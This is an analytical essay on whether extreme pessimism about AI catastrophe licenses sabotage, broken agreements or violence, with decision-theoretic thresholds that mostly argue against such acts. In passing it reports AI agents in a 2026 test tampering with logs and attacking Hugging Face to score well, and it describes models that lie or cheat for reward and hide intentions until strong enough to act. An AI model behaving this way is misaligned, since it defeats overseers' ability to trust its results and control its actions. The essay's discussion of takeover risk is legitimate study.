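# Hopelessness as a License for Drastic or Unilateral Action in AI Strategy

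## What it means to treat most worlds as lost

Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humanity will probably lose control of the most advanced systems, and that most people, perhaps everyone, will die as a result. Someone who believes this can easily conclude that there is little left to damage. Acts they would otherwise rule out, such as sabotaging a rival's laboratory or withdrawing from a safety agreement, then start to look acceptable. The argument from hopelessness is the inference from "most worlds are lost" to "drastic or unilateral action is permitted".

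In this debate, a drastic act has large, hard-to-reverse effects and breaks laws, agreements or widely held moral rules. Many drastic acts are also unilateral, meaning that a single person, company or state takes them for everyone, without the agreement of the others who could have taken them or who will live with the results.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

The worry begins with how companies make AI systems, because engineers do not write out a system's behavior line by line. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, describes a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting system talks like a person. That system also does things nobody chose. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the field's best-known pessimists, but less pessimistic people in the field also accept this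 account.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, describes what goes wrong more specifically in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He explains that training favors whatever earns a high score, so it tends to produce models that pursue high scores, and some of them lie or cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

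Christiano's main example comes from a 2026 OpenAI test of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents tampered with logs and attacked the software platform Hugging Face to do well on the test. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. That makes it good evidence that training can produce systems that break rules to score well, but much weaker evidence that such systems would one day win a contest with governments.

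Pessimists base that second claim mostly on the speed of AI progress. AI companies want their systems to do the research that improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would follow if machine learning went the same way. One possibility is that systems far more capable than any person will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Yudkowsky adds that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. If a system can hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them, engineers may not get a second try.

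Competition and poor security may help explain why AI companies do not simply stop. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that security at the leading laboratories is so poor that if a company held back a dangerous system for safety's sake, someone might well steal it.

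Every link in this chain has critics, and the link from capability to takeover has the most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers flatly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. They also think that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI changes society more than AI's raw ability will.

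### What a probability of doom measures

People in the field often summarize all of this with a "probability of doom", or p(doom), which is someone's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control.

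Informed opinion on AI risk is sharply divided in late 2026. On November 9 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and not even an American president could stop them. The next day Kapoor and colleagues, who gave no probability of doom, announced a new research organization built on the view that institutions will slow AI's effects and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense against its risks.

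People who give figures are often answering different questions. In September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, as Infobae notes. The figure in the November lecture was about 50 percent, but only if companies build AI as fast and as carelessly as they can, which Christiano does not expect. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), said publicly that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent, which prompted the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The estimates at the two extremes come from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy,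 who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Surveys of AI researchers find less pessimism. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the English wording. In the round taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 1 to 25 percent, as Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

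In May and June 2026, a different panel answered the narrower question of how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Thinking that most worlds are lost means putting the probability of catastrophe above one half. In the AI Impacts survey, only 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or higher, so the share who put it above 50 must be smaller. The survey has real weaknesses, since one in ten of those invited replied, the answers predate nearly two years of fast progress, and its designers suspect that it underrepresents staff at the leading companies. Still, someone who thinks most worlds are lost should know that this is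 a minority view among people who publish on AI. That is easy to forget when surrounded by people who are worried. Before a public event at Harvard University on AI's existential risks, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. The first reason the study gives is that these people had chosen to come.

Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these figures. The people who offer them mostly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent and calls such estimates gut feeling. Christiano says there is no quantitative model to consult and no class of similar past events, so any number expresses a subjective opinion. A guess of that kind can be a good reason to worry, change careers or ask for new laws, but it is a poor basis for any plan that would make sense if the true figure were 99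 percent and would be a disaster if it were 80.

A probability of doom usually includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Christiano's coin-flip estimate falls once one allows for governments and companies reacting. A reader of Hanania's essay made the same point about optimistic forecasters, some of whom are presumably counting on governments to ban or curb the technology. To reason about what anyone should do, one has to separate that guess from the rest of the estimate.

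### Lost worlds and savable worlds

A "world" here is a possible future, one complete way that things might go, consistent with what people know now. Only one of these futures will happen, but people speak of many because they don't know which one it will be. Someone whose probability of doom is 90 percent can say that, out of a hundred equally likely worlds, ninety are lost.

A lost world is one in which AI catastrophe happens unless something unexpected intervenes. Some worlds are lost by default, meaning that ordinary efforts fail but a drastic act might prevent the catastrophe. Others are lost regardless of what anyone does. A savable world is one in which ordinary, cooperative effort, such as research, legislation, treaties, and companies keeping their promises, would be enough to prevent catastrophe. This includes worlds in which AI turns out to be fairly easy to control.

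Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the hundred worlds are savable, thirty are lost by default and sixty are lost regardless. The probability of doom is 90 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show how the lost worlds divide between the two kinds. Two people can agree on it and still disagree about almost everything practical. One may think that no one could work out how to control a superhuman system in the time available, even with several extra years, and so count nearly all the lost worlds as lost regardless. The other may think the technical problem is quite solvable if somebody forced the companies to wait. That person will count many worlds as lost by default and find drastic action far more tempting.

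A company director or government minister considering a drastic act cannot first check whether the actual world is one of the thirty. All hundred worlds look the same to them when they decide, so whoever decides to act does so in every one.

### The losing card player

The reasoning that makes desperate measures attractive is sound in some settings, most clearly in card games. An "out" is a card that would still win the game for a player who is otherwise going to lose. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, brought the word into the AI debate from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In the AI setting, an out is any development that would still allow survival from a losing position.

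Suppose a player in a card game can survive one more attack from her opponent but not two, however she defends, so she has only this turn and the next. The opponent has seven life points. Her only creature deals two points of damage each time it attacks, and nothing blocks it. Her deck has thirty cards left, including just one spell that deals three.

She should attack this turn and plan the whole turn around drawing the spell, even though she probably won't draw it. If the creature attacks now and again next turn, it deals four of the seven damage she needs, and the spell would deal the other three. That gives her a one in thirty chance. Keeping the creature home as a defender this turn is more cautious and would reduce the damage she takes, but she would certainly lose, because one attack next turn plus the spell deals only five.

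The reckless move is right for two reasons. If the spell does not come, she loses either way, and a crushing defeat counts the same as a narrow one, so the move leaves her no worse off in the twenty-nine cases where it fails. She also knows her deck, so she can count the cards and be sure that the spell is her only hope.

### The argument in four premises

If AI strategy were like that game, the argument from hopelessness would follow quite naturally:

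1. Most worlds are lost by default.
2. Harm done in a lost world costs nothing, because the catastrophe will destroy whatever the harm touches.
3. A drastic act has some chance of rescuing a lost world.
4. Ordinary restraint, such as obeying the law, keeping agreements and waiting for others to consent, has no comparable chance.

Therefore the drastic act is permissible, or even obligatory.

The first premise requires more than a high probability of doom. Most worlds must be lost by default, in a way that still allows rescue. In the invented example above, the probability of doom is 90 percent, but the premise fails because only thirty worlds in a hundred are lost by default. A defender can instead claim that worlds lost by default greatly outnumber the savable ones, and the argument remains almost as persuasive.

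Premise 2 is the card player's thought that a crushing defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Taken literally, it is false, because people in a lost world go on living until the catastrophe, perhaps for years, and anyone a drastic act kills or ruins loses those years. A defender can more plausibly say that these harms are small compared with the survival of humanity. But once the harm counts for almost nothing, the chance of rescue in premise 3 no longer has to be large, and a plan with one chance in ten thousand is as easy to justify as a plan with one chance in two.

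The third and fourth premises are claims about how the world works, and even someone extremely pessimistic about AI can reject them. Yudkowsky rejects them in the case of private violence. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than reduce the death toll by 5 percent, because other researchers and companies would fill the gap. He also remarks that the people who insist that believers in extinction should favor violence usually don't hold that belief themselves, and are more often opponents of AI regulation who want it to have unacceptable consequences. Many pessimists have never made the argument, and some have spent years arguing against it, so attributing it to anyone takes some care.

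People can use the argument to excuse three quite different kinds of action. One is forcibly stopping others from building dangerous AI, by sabotage, military attack or a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to end everyone else's efforts. Another is abandoning agreements or commitments. A company that promised to go slowly may conclude that its rivals will not, that its own restraint saves nobody, and that it may as well race. The third is violence by private persons against researchers, executives or buildings. Breaking a corporate promise differs from private violence in most respects, and a verdict on one does not settle the other, but the excuse has the same structure in both cases.

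The argument applies only partly to some forceful policies. Yudkowsky favors an international ban on further escalation of AI capabilities. If diplomacy failed, the great powers would enforce the ban by destroying a rogue data center with conventional weapons. Such a strike would be drastic, but it would rest on a published rule and the agreement of several states, though not on the consent of the country it hit. The case for it also doesn't depend on believing that harm no longer matters.

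Someone who is resigned starts from the same gloomy estimate but concludes that, since nothing will help, one may as well do nothing. That conclusion makes sense if nearly all the remaining worlds are lost regardless, but a drastic act would then be as pointless as any other. The argument from hopelessness therefore needs an odd combination of despair about everything cooperative and some real hope for the desperate measure. Anyone who holds both should be able to explain why their pessimism doesn't extend to that measure.

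The other attitude, working where effort can matter, is sound. A researcher who suspects that some versions of the control problem are impossible can sensibly ignore those and study the versions that a good idea might solve. Ladish recommends something close to this. Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. Ladish also denies that looking for outs is a license for crazy or violent plans. The researcher and the would-be saboteur share the principle of setting aside worlds where their choice makes no difference. The researcher applies it correctly, and will have wasted some years of work if the chosen version of the problem turns out not to be the real one. The saboteur misapplies it by also setting aside the savable worlds, where sabotage would make a difference too.

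The main objection to the argument from hopelessness is that nobody can perform a drastic act only in the lost worlds. The same act also takes place in the savable ones, where it can do real harm. It can wreck a treaty that was about to succeed, teach rival laboratories never to trust each other, or convince the public that people who warn about AI are dangerous. Unless the act rescues some of the lost worlds, the savable ones hold all the lasting value, and the fewer of them there are, the larger each one's share of humanity's remaining chance. In the example with a hundred worlds, an act that ruins five of the ten savable ones cuts the chance of survival from 10 percent to 5, and it would have to rescue at least five of the thirty that were lost by default to make up for this.

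## When pessimism favors a drastic act, in numbers

An act that ruins some savable worlds can still be worth performing if it rescues enough lost ones. Whether it does depends on three probabilities. L is the chance that the world is lost if nobody performs the drastic act, r is the chance that the act rescues the world given that it was lost, and h is the chance that the act ruins the world given that it was savable. I assume at first that every lost world is lost by default, so the act has the same chance of rescuing any of them.

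Without the act, the chance of survival is 1 − L. The act adds the lost worlds it rescues and takes away the savable worlds it ruins:

change in the chance of survival = L × r − (1 − L) × h

This is positive, and the act helps, only when

L > h / (h + r)

Expressed as odds, the same condition is that lost worlds must outnumber savable ones by more than h/r to one. If an act is fifteen times as likely to ruin a savable world as to rescue a lost one, it helps on balance only if there are more than fifteen lost worlds for every savable one.

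If r = 0.02 and h = 0.30, the act rescues one lost world in fifty and ruins three savable worlds in ten. The threshold is then 0.30/0.32, or 93.75 percent. These values of r and h are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for any real act.

| Chance the world is lost | Survival without the act | Points gained by rescue | Points lost by ruin | Survival with the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
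| 20% | 80% | 0.4 | 24 | 56.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 15 | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.6 | 6 | 15.6% |
| 93.75% | 6.25% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 6.25% |
| 97% | 3% | 1.94 | 0.9 | about 4% |

At a 97 percent chance of doom, the argument from hopelessness works, because the act raises humanity's chance of survival from 3 percent to about 4. The act will probably fail, but the 4 percent figure already includes its failure in forty-nine of every fifty worlds that would otherwise be lost. Anyone who accepts these numbers and cares only about survival should favor the act. An opponent who accepts them has to object on other grounds, such as the rights of the people the act would hurt.

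The formula also leaves out the harm that the act does in a lost world it fails to rescue. This omission favors the argument because it assumes all of premise 2, that such harm doesn't matter.

At 80 percent, still a very gloomy view, the same act cuts the chance of survival from 20 percent to 15.6. Most published estimates of catastrophe are far lower. In September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic set off public alarm about extinction, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave researchers' odds of catastrophe as 10 percent, 20 percent and "sometimes far higher". For someone who believes 20 percent, the act in the table would be one of the worst things anyone could do, because it would give up nearly a quarter of all possible futures to gain less than half of one percent. Only people who put the odds far higher could begin to argue for it.

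A defender of a drastic act does better to argue about h and r than about L. Suppose the act has a one in ten chance of rescuing a lost world (r) and a one in twenty chance of ruining a savable one (h). The threshold for L then drops to one third, so a person of ordinary pessimism might favor the act. The quality of the plan therefore matters at least as much as how bad the outlook is, and a defender who argues only that the situation is desperate has left out most of the argument.

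There is some reason to expect h to be larger than r. In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader remarked that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that this was a fair worry but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such incompetence limits the damage, but it doesn't strengthen the argument from hopelessness, because it lowers r along with h and the threshold depends only on their ratio. If incompetence halves both numbers, the threshold stays at 93.75 percent. In practice it probably lowers r more, since a bungled attack rescues nobody and can still start a scandal or a crackdown.

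### Acts that rescue nothing

Some drastic acts have no real chance of rescuing anything. For these, r is zero, so the threshold is h/h, or 100 percent. No degree of pessimism short of certainty can favor such an act, and even certainty would only make it pointless.

With h at 0.30, the act reduces the chance of survival by three tenths, whatever the starting chance: from 20 percent to 14 percent, from 3 percent to 2.1 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent. Greater pessimism makes the absolute loss smaller but never turns it into a gain.

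This is easy to overlook because a high probability of doom feels as though it should justify something. An April 2026 forum essay, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, makes a similar point about ordinary safety work. A Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward that will almost certainly never come. Critics sometimes accuse people who work on AI safety of falling for one, and the usual reply is that doom is quite likely. The essay rejects that reply because what matters is the chance that *you* avert doom. It argues that this chance is high enough, since most readers are about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies and can influence someone who influences someone. That may well be right, but influence through acquaintances is persuasion, so the argument supports a positive r for writing letters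 and talking to people, not for sabotage.

Economists have found something close to this result in the study of bankruptcy. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) considers a cautious person whose losses stop at a floor, because creditors cannot legally take more than the person has. If the person's other affairs will certainly leave them at the floor, they have nothing to lose and should accept every gamble, however bad. But if they have any chance of ending up above it, they should turn down a gamble that loses money on average, provided the stakes are small enough. The limit to small stakes matters here because drastic acts have large ones. Someone who is nearly bankrupt can find a large bad gamble attractive because it has a large prize, which is the case of a positive r. A gamble with no prize is harmless only if ruin is already certain.

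### Measuring the loss in log odds

A fall in the chance of survival from 3 percent to 2.1 percent looks negligible, and a person who feels hopeless will be inclined to dismiss it. Log odds make the size of the loss easier to see. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base 2 logarithms, the unit is a bit, and losing one bit halves the odds.

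The act lowers the chance from 3 percent to 2.1 percent, so the odds fall from about 0.031 (0.03/0.97) to about 0.021. The base-2 logarithm of the odds falls from −5.01 to −5.54, a loss of about half a bit. If the starting chance were 0.1 percent, losing the same three tenths of it would be a fall of only 0.03 percentage points, but the log odds would still fall by about half a bit. The same holds for any smaller starting chance.

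Ladish takes from Yudkowsky the aim of maximizing the log odds of humanity's survival. One reader of Ladish's essay reasonably asked what the logarithm adds. It never changes whether an act is good or bad, because anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds, but it helps in comparing the sizes of effects. Suppose that, when survival is unlikely, a good safety project improves the odds by 5 percent. Seven or eight such projects would have to succeed to make up for that half-bit loss. A pessimist who thinks those projects are worth several careers cannot consistently call the damage negligible.

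Log odds can mislead in the other direction. When survival is as likely as not, the same act, with no chance of rescue, lowers the chance of survival by fifteen percentage points. That is a far greater loss of expected lives than a drop of nine tenths of a point, but it is less than twice as large in log odds. The decision whether to act should therefore rest on plain probabilities. Even a drop of nine tenths of a percentage point, applied to the eight billion people now alive, means more than seventy million expected deaths.

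### Worlds that nothing would rescue

Some lost worlds would be lost whatever anyone did, and the act has no chance of rescuing those. The figures so far don't account for this. Suppose that only a fifth of lost worlds are lost by default and so could be rescued. The act's chance of rescuing a lost world picked at random is then a fifth of 0.02, or 0.004, and the threshold rises to 0.30/0.304, about 98.7 percent. At L = 97 percent, where the act looked worthwhile before, it now lowers the chance of survival from 3 percent to about 2.5 percent. To break even at that level, about 46 percent of lost worlds would have to be rescuable.

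Worlds that would be lost with or without the act don't affect the calculation. With these values of r and h, the act is favored only if worlds lost by default outnumber savable worlds by more than fifteen to one. In the example, about nineteen worlds in a hundred are lost by default and three are savable, a ratio of only six and a half to one. Two people who both put the chance of loss at 97 percent can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

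Some reasons for pessimism, such as doubt that anyone could ever control a superhuman system, also move worlds from "lost by default" to "lost regardless". Suppose someone starts with a 97 percent probability of doom and believes that every lost world could be rescued. Bad news about the control problem then halves the share of worlds they expect to survive by default, from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises their probability of doom to 98.5 percent. It also persuades them that four fifths of the lost worlds are beyond help. The drastic act, which used to raise the chance of survival, now lowers it from 1.5 percent to about 1.44 percent, so they have less reason to take it even though they are more pessimistic.

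If people are pessimistic about companies and governments rather than about the technical problem, a forced halt could prevent disaster in most of the scenarios where they expect it. The argument from hopelessness is strongest in this case, and most serious proposals for drastic action start from a similar view.

Extreme estimates of doom are harder to combine with a useful value of r. At Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 percent, an act with r = 0.02 would raise the chance of survival from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent, or roughly two hundred times. Anyone who reasons this way is claiming that this one plan has one chance in fifty of working, while everything else humanity might try, including research, lawmaking and luck, has one chance in ten thousand combined. This position is consistent, but it claims a great deal for a single plan.

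The value of a rescue also depends on how long it lasts. *High risk, low reward* examines a model that discounts the value of each future century by the chance that humanity dies out before reaching it. It finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to arrive soon afterwards. The same applies to worlds rescued by a drastic act. If half of them suffer the catastrophe a little later, r is effectively 0.01 and the threshold is about 96.8 percent. A person at 97 percent would then gain almost nothing from the act, which would raise survival from 3 percent to 3.07.

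### Small differences near certainty

The difference between 90 percent and 97 percent pessimism can determine whether the act is justified. At 90 percent there are nine lost worlds for each savable one, and at 97 percent there are about thirty-two. With r = 0.02 and h = 0.30, someone at 90 percent should not act, because the act would cut the chance of survival from 10 percent to 8.8 percent, but someone at 97 percent should go ahead. The rescue chance, r, must be estimated just as precisely. At 97 percent, an r of 2 percent justifies the act and an r of 0.9 percent does not, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two for an act that nobody has ever tried.

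People are not good at this kind of judgment. In research published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics. According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of those they considered sure things did not. If a person who gives humanity little or no chance is wrong about as often as those experts were, the real chance of survival is around 15 percent, and the act in the example would reduce it to about 12 percent.

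The error rate for AI forecasts may be quite different, since Tetlock's questions were mostly more familiar. His experts could also learn the answers in time to correct their views, which forecasters of extinction can't do.

Discussion doesn't seem to help much either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with proven records of accurate prediction, discussed their estimates of threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months, and with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's estimates. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later report by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups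 had been about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer the specialists' figures to the superforecasters', and in any case accuracy over three years may not carry over to forecasts of a catastrophe decades away.

Someone who says 90 percent when the evidence supports 97 will wrongly hold back, and by the numbers above that mistake lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, nearly as much as the opposite mistake. Unreliable judgment alone is therefore not a reason for restraint. But an estimate close to 100 percent can be too high by much more than it can be too low, and accounting for ordinary doubt about one's own reasoning lowers it. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure of an argument that puts the chance of a lost world at 98 percent, and would say 40 percent if the argument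 turned out to be wrong. The weighted average is 92.2 percent, which is below the threshold, so a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the main argument is enough to reverse the decision. A pessimist may also have overlooked a route to survival. And where many people can each make this calculation, those who act will tend to be the ones who have overestimated the benefit.

### Gambling for resurrection

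Political leaders may also take bad gambles when they are losing. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a head of state who knows much more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do. The citizens can't tell whether a war was a sensible decision at the time, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also makes a leader whose war is going badly continue fighting when well-informed citizens would stop. Such a leader will lose office if the fighting ends now, but will keep it if the war turns around. If the war gets worse, the leader is removed, as would have happened anyway, and the soldiers and citizens bear the additional losses.

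Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the leader hides anything. In their model, leaders care only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of the people who choose the leader. A leader facing a bad outcome has much to gain from an improvement and little to lose from a further decline. Such a leader prefers a gamble to a certain, moderate defeat, while one who is comfortably ahead prefers to play safe. Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's political leaders at the end of 1916 were so desperate for a "sufficient peace" that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States did enter the war, and Germany lost. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, model how long leaders last and find the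 same pattern, with democratic leaders generally avoiding disputes with other states except when they face a heightened risk of removal.

The gamble becomes attractive because the person deciding can lose only so much, even when the total damage can be greater. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. An AI assistant earns 10 points for satisfying a user and loses 20 for a dissatisfying answer or 100 for a terrible one. A moderate answer satisfies the user nine times in ten and otherwise loses 20 points, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user nineteen times in twenty but otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5, so the moderate answer is better. But suppose the assistant has only 10 points left, the conversation ends when they run out, and this is the last question.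 The assistant can now lose at most 10 points, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to it and the detailed one 9. An assistant maximizing its own score therefore picks the detailed answer, and the user bears the other 90 points of damage when it goes wrong.

The cap has this effect because no questions remain. When the conversation might continue, an assistant that runs out of points also loses everything it could have earned later, which is a reason for caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues separate these two influences in their equations, and either can be stronger, depending on how many points the assistant has and how many rounds remain.

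Humanity's losses also have a floor, because it can go extinct only once. Premise 2 is right that this floor exists in a lost world. In a savable world, however, the act can destroy the whole future that people would otherwise have had. A person who acts for humanity has to count that loss in full, just as the citizens in the war model have to count the soldiers. Even a selfish person would have a reason to count it, because they too would go on living in a savable world. The wartime leader will lose office in any case, but the difficulty for the would-be rescuer is not knowing whether the catastrophe is coming regardless.

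Some people defend risky acts more subtly, arguing that survival requires a minimum level of preparation, so someone who expects to fall short should prefer a wide spread of outcomes to a narrow one. Suppose that humanity survives if its preparations score at least 10. A gamble that adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability turns certain failure at a score of 6 into an even chance of survival, and certain success at 12 into an even chance of failure. The argument is correct, and the formula already covers it. The gamble rescues half of the lost worlds and ruins half of the savable ones, so r and h are equal and the threshold is 50 percent. The argument therefore assumes that the act is as likely to rescue a losing position as to ruin a winning one. Goemans and Fey make a related assumption, for simplicity, that all their gambles have the same average outcome. A real act of sabotage may not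 meet either assumption, and if it is fifteen times more likely to ruin than to rescue, the threshold is back at 93.75 percent.

Applying the cap to savable worlds as well effectively sets h to zero. The threshold then falls to zero too, and the argument no longer depends on hopelessness, because any act with any chance of rescue would be worth performing even if the probability of doom were 1 percent.

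Some people in the AI debate are in the position of the losing leader. An executive whose company is about to fall behind for good will lose the same position and fortune whether the company's last gamble only fails or also does enormous damage. If that executive says humanity has nothing left to lose, they may be counting only their own losses.

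## Why betting on one unlikely rescue goes wrong

Premise 4 of the argument from hopelessness is that ordinary restraint is far less likely to succeed than the drastic act. Someone who believes this can answer any doubt about a desperate plan by saying that if the plan fails, we are all dead anyway, so we may as well act as if it will work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects that reply, although he is among the most pessimistic people in the field. On April 1, 2022, he published a post announcing "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Jeffrey Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say much the same on other days and was fairly sure that most of it was serious.

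Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He imagined a researcher finding signs that an AI system was planning to deceive its operators. The managers would carry on because the signs were uncertain, rivals were close behind, and nobody knew what else to do. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later. He therefore agreed that humanity would not survive in most possible futures and that ordinary efforts would almost certainly fail, but he did not think desperate schemes would do any better.

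### Yudkowsky's replies to the clever scheme

Much of the post is a dialogue with an imagined questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world and argues that all the value lies in the worlds where the scheme works.

Yudkowsky's main answer is that if humanity survives from such a bad position, it will be because the pessimists were wrong about something important and the problem was easier than they believed. Nobody can tell in advance what they will turn out to be wrong about. The people who benefit will be those who kept an accurate picture of their situation and still had the resources to act on the discovery. A person who stakes everything on one scheme is betting that the pessimists are wrong about the particular thing that scheme depends on.

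Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pessimists could be wrong in twenty independent ways, each with a 1 percent chance. The chance that they are wrong in at least one of these ways is about 18 percent. If general preparation could take advantage of that half the time, it would have about a 9 percent chance of success, while a plan that depends on their being wrong in one particular way would have at most a 1 percent chance.

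He also observes that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves they are doomed if it is true, so they assume it is false. Someone planning to sabotage a laboratory might assume that no rival will take its place, that the government will respond by restricting AI rather than protecting the companies, and that researchers will use the extra time to solve the control problem. If each assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the saboteur is planning for a situation that has only a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

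The assumptions may not be independent. A government that restricted AI would also stop rivals from filling the gap, so the first two could easily be true together. That raises the chance that all the assumptions are true, but that chance cannot exceed 10 percent, the chance of each assumption on its own.

If a plan's assumptions have a 0.1 percent chance of holding, then even if the plan always works when they hold, it rescues only one lost world in a thousand. If it also ruins one savable world in a hundred, it does more good than harm only when the chance that the world is lost exceeds about 91 percent. If it ruins thirty in a hundred, as in the earlier example, the threshold is about 99.7 percent.

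Yudkowsky remarks that if there were a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't count how often they have done so. Some assumptions are still safe to plan around, such as that there is some time left, because every route to survival requires it. Ladish similarly distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. The saboteur's three assumptions are comfortable improbabilities, because humanity could survive in many ways that don't involve them.

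Yudkowsky next replies that plans in a field where nobody has tried anything like them work less often than they seem likely to. If a scheme there seems 40 percent likely to succeed, he puts its real chance at zero. Even a scheme that seemed certain to him might have only a 50 percent chance. He compares alignment to rocketry and computer security, where many things can go wrong and surprises rarely help the engineer. If an engineer's theory of rocketry is mistaken, the rocket explodes even earlier than expected rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

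Yudkowsky's figure of zero is surely an exaggeration, and he supports it with analogies rather than a count of past schemes. But even a partial discount can be enough to rule out the act. If the act in the earlier table rescued 40 percent of lost worlds instead of 2 percent, its threshold would fall from 93.75 percent to about 43 percent. A planner with no trial runs has little basis for choosing between those two rates and a strong motive to believe the higher one.

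The same discount applies to ordinary safety research, and Yudkowsky applies it there too. He was scathing about nearly every research program then under way, including MIRI's own. The two kinds of plan differ in what happens when they fail. One reader, in the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, said he preferred safety work that "doesn't blow up if assumptions aren't met".

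Finally, Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes usually do active harm, partly because their planners stop listening to objections. Someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're doomed" won't fix the flaws in a plan. Such schemes also take money and talented people away from work that might have prepared humanity for an unexpected opportunity. He objects to public panic because it would lead others to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves. Ethics aside, he also opposes lying for the cause, because people who have learned to distrust the pessimists won't cooperate with them when an opportunity comes.

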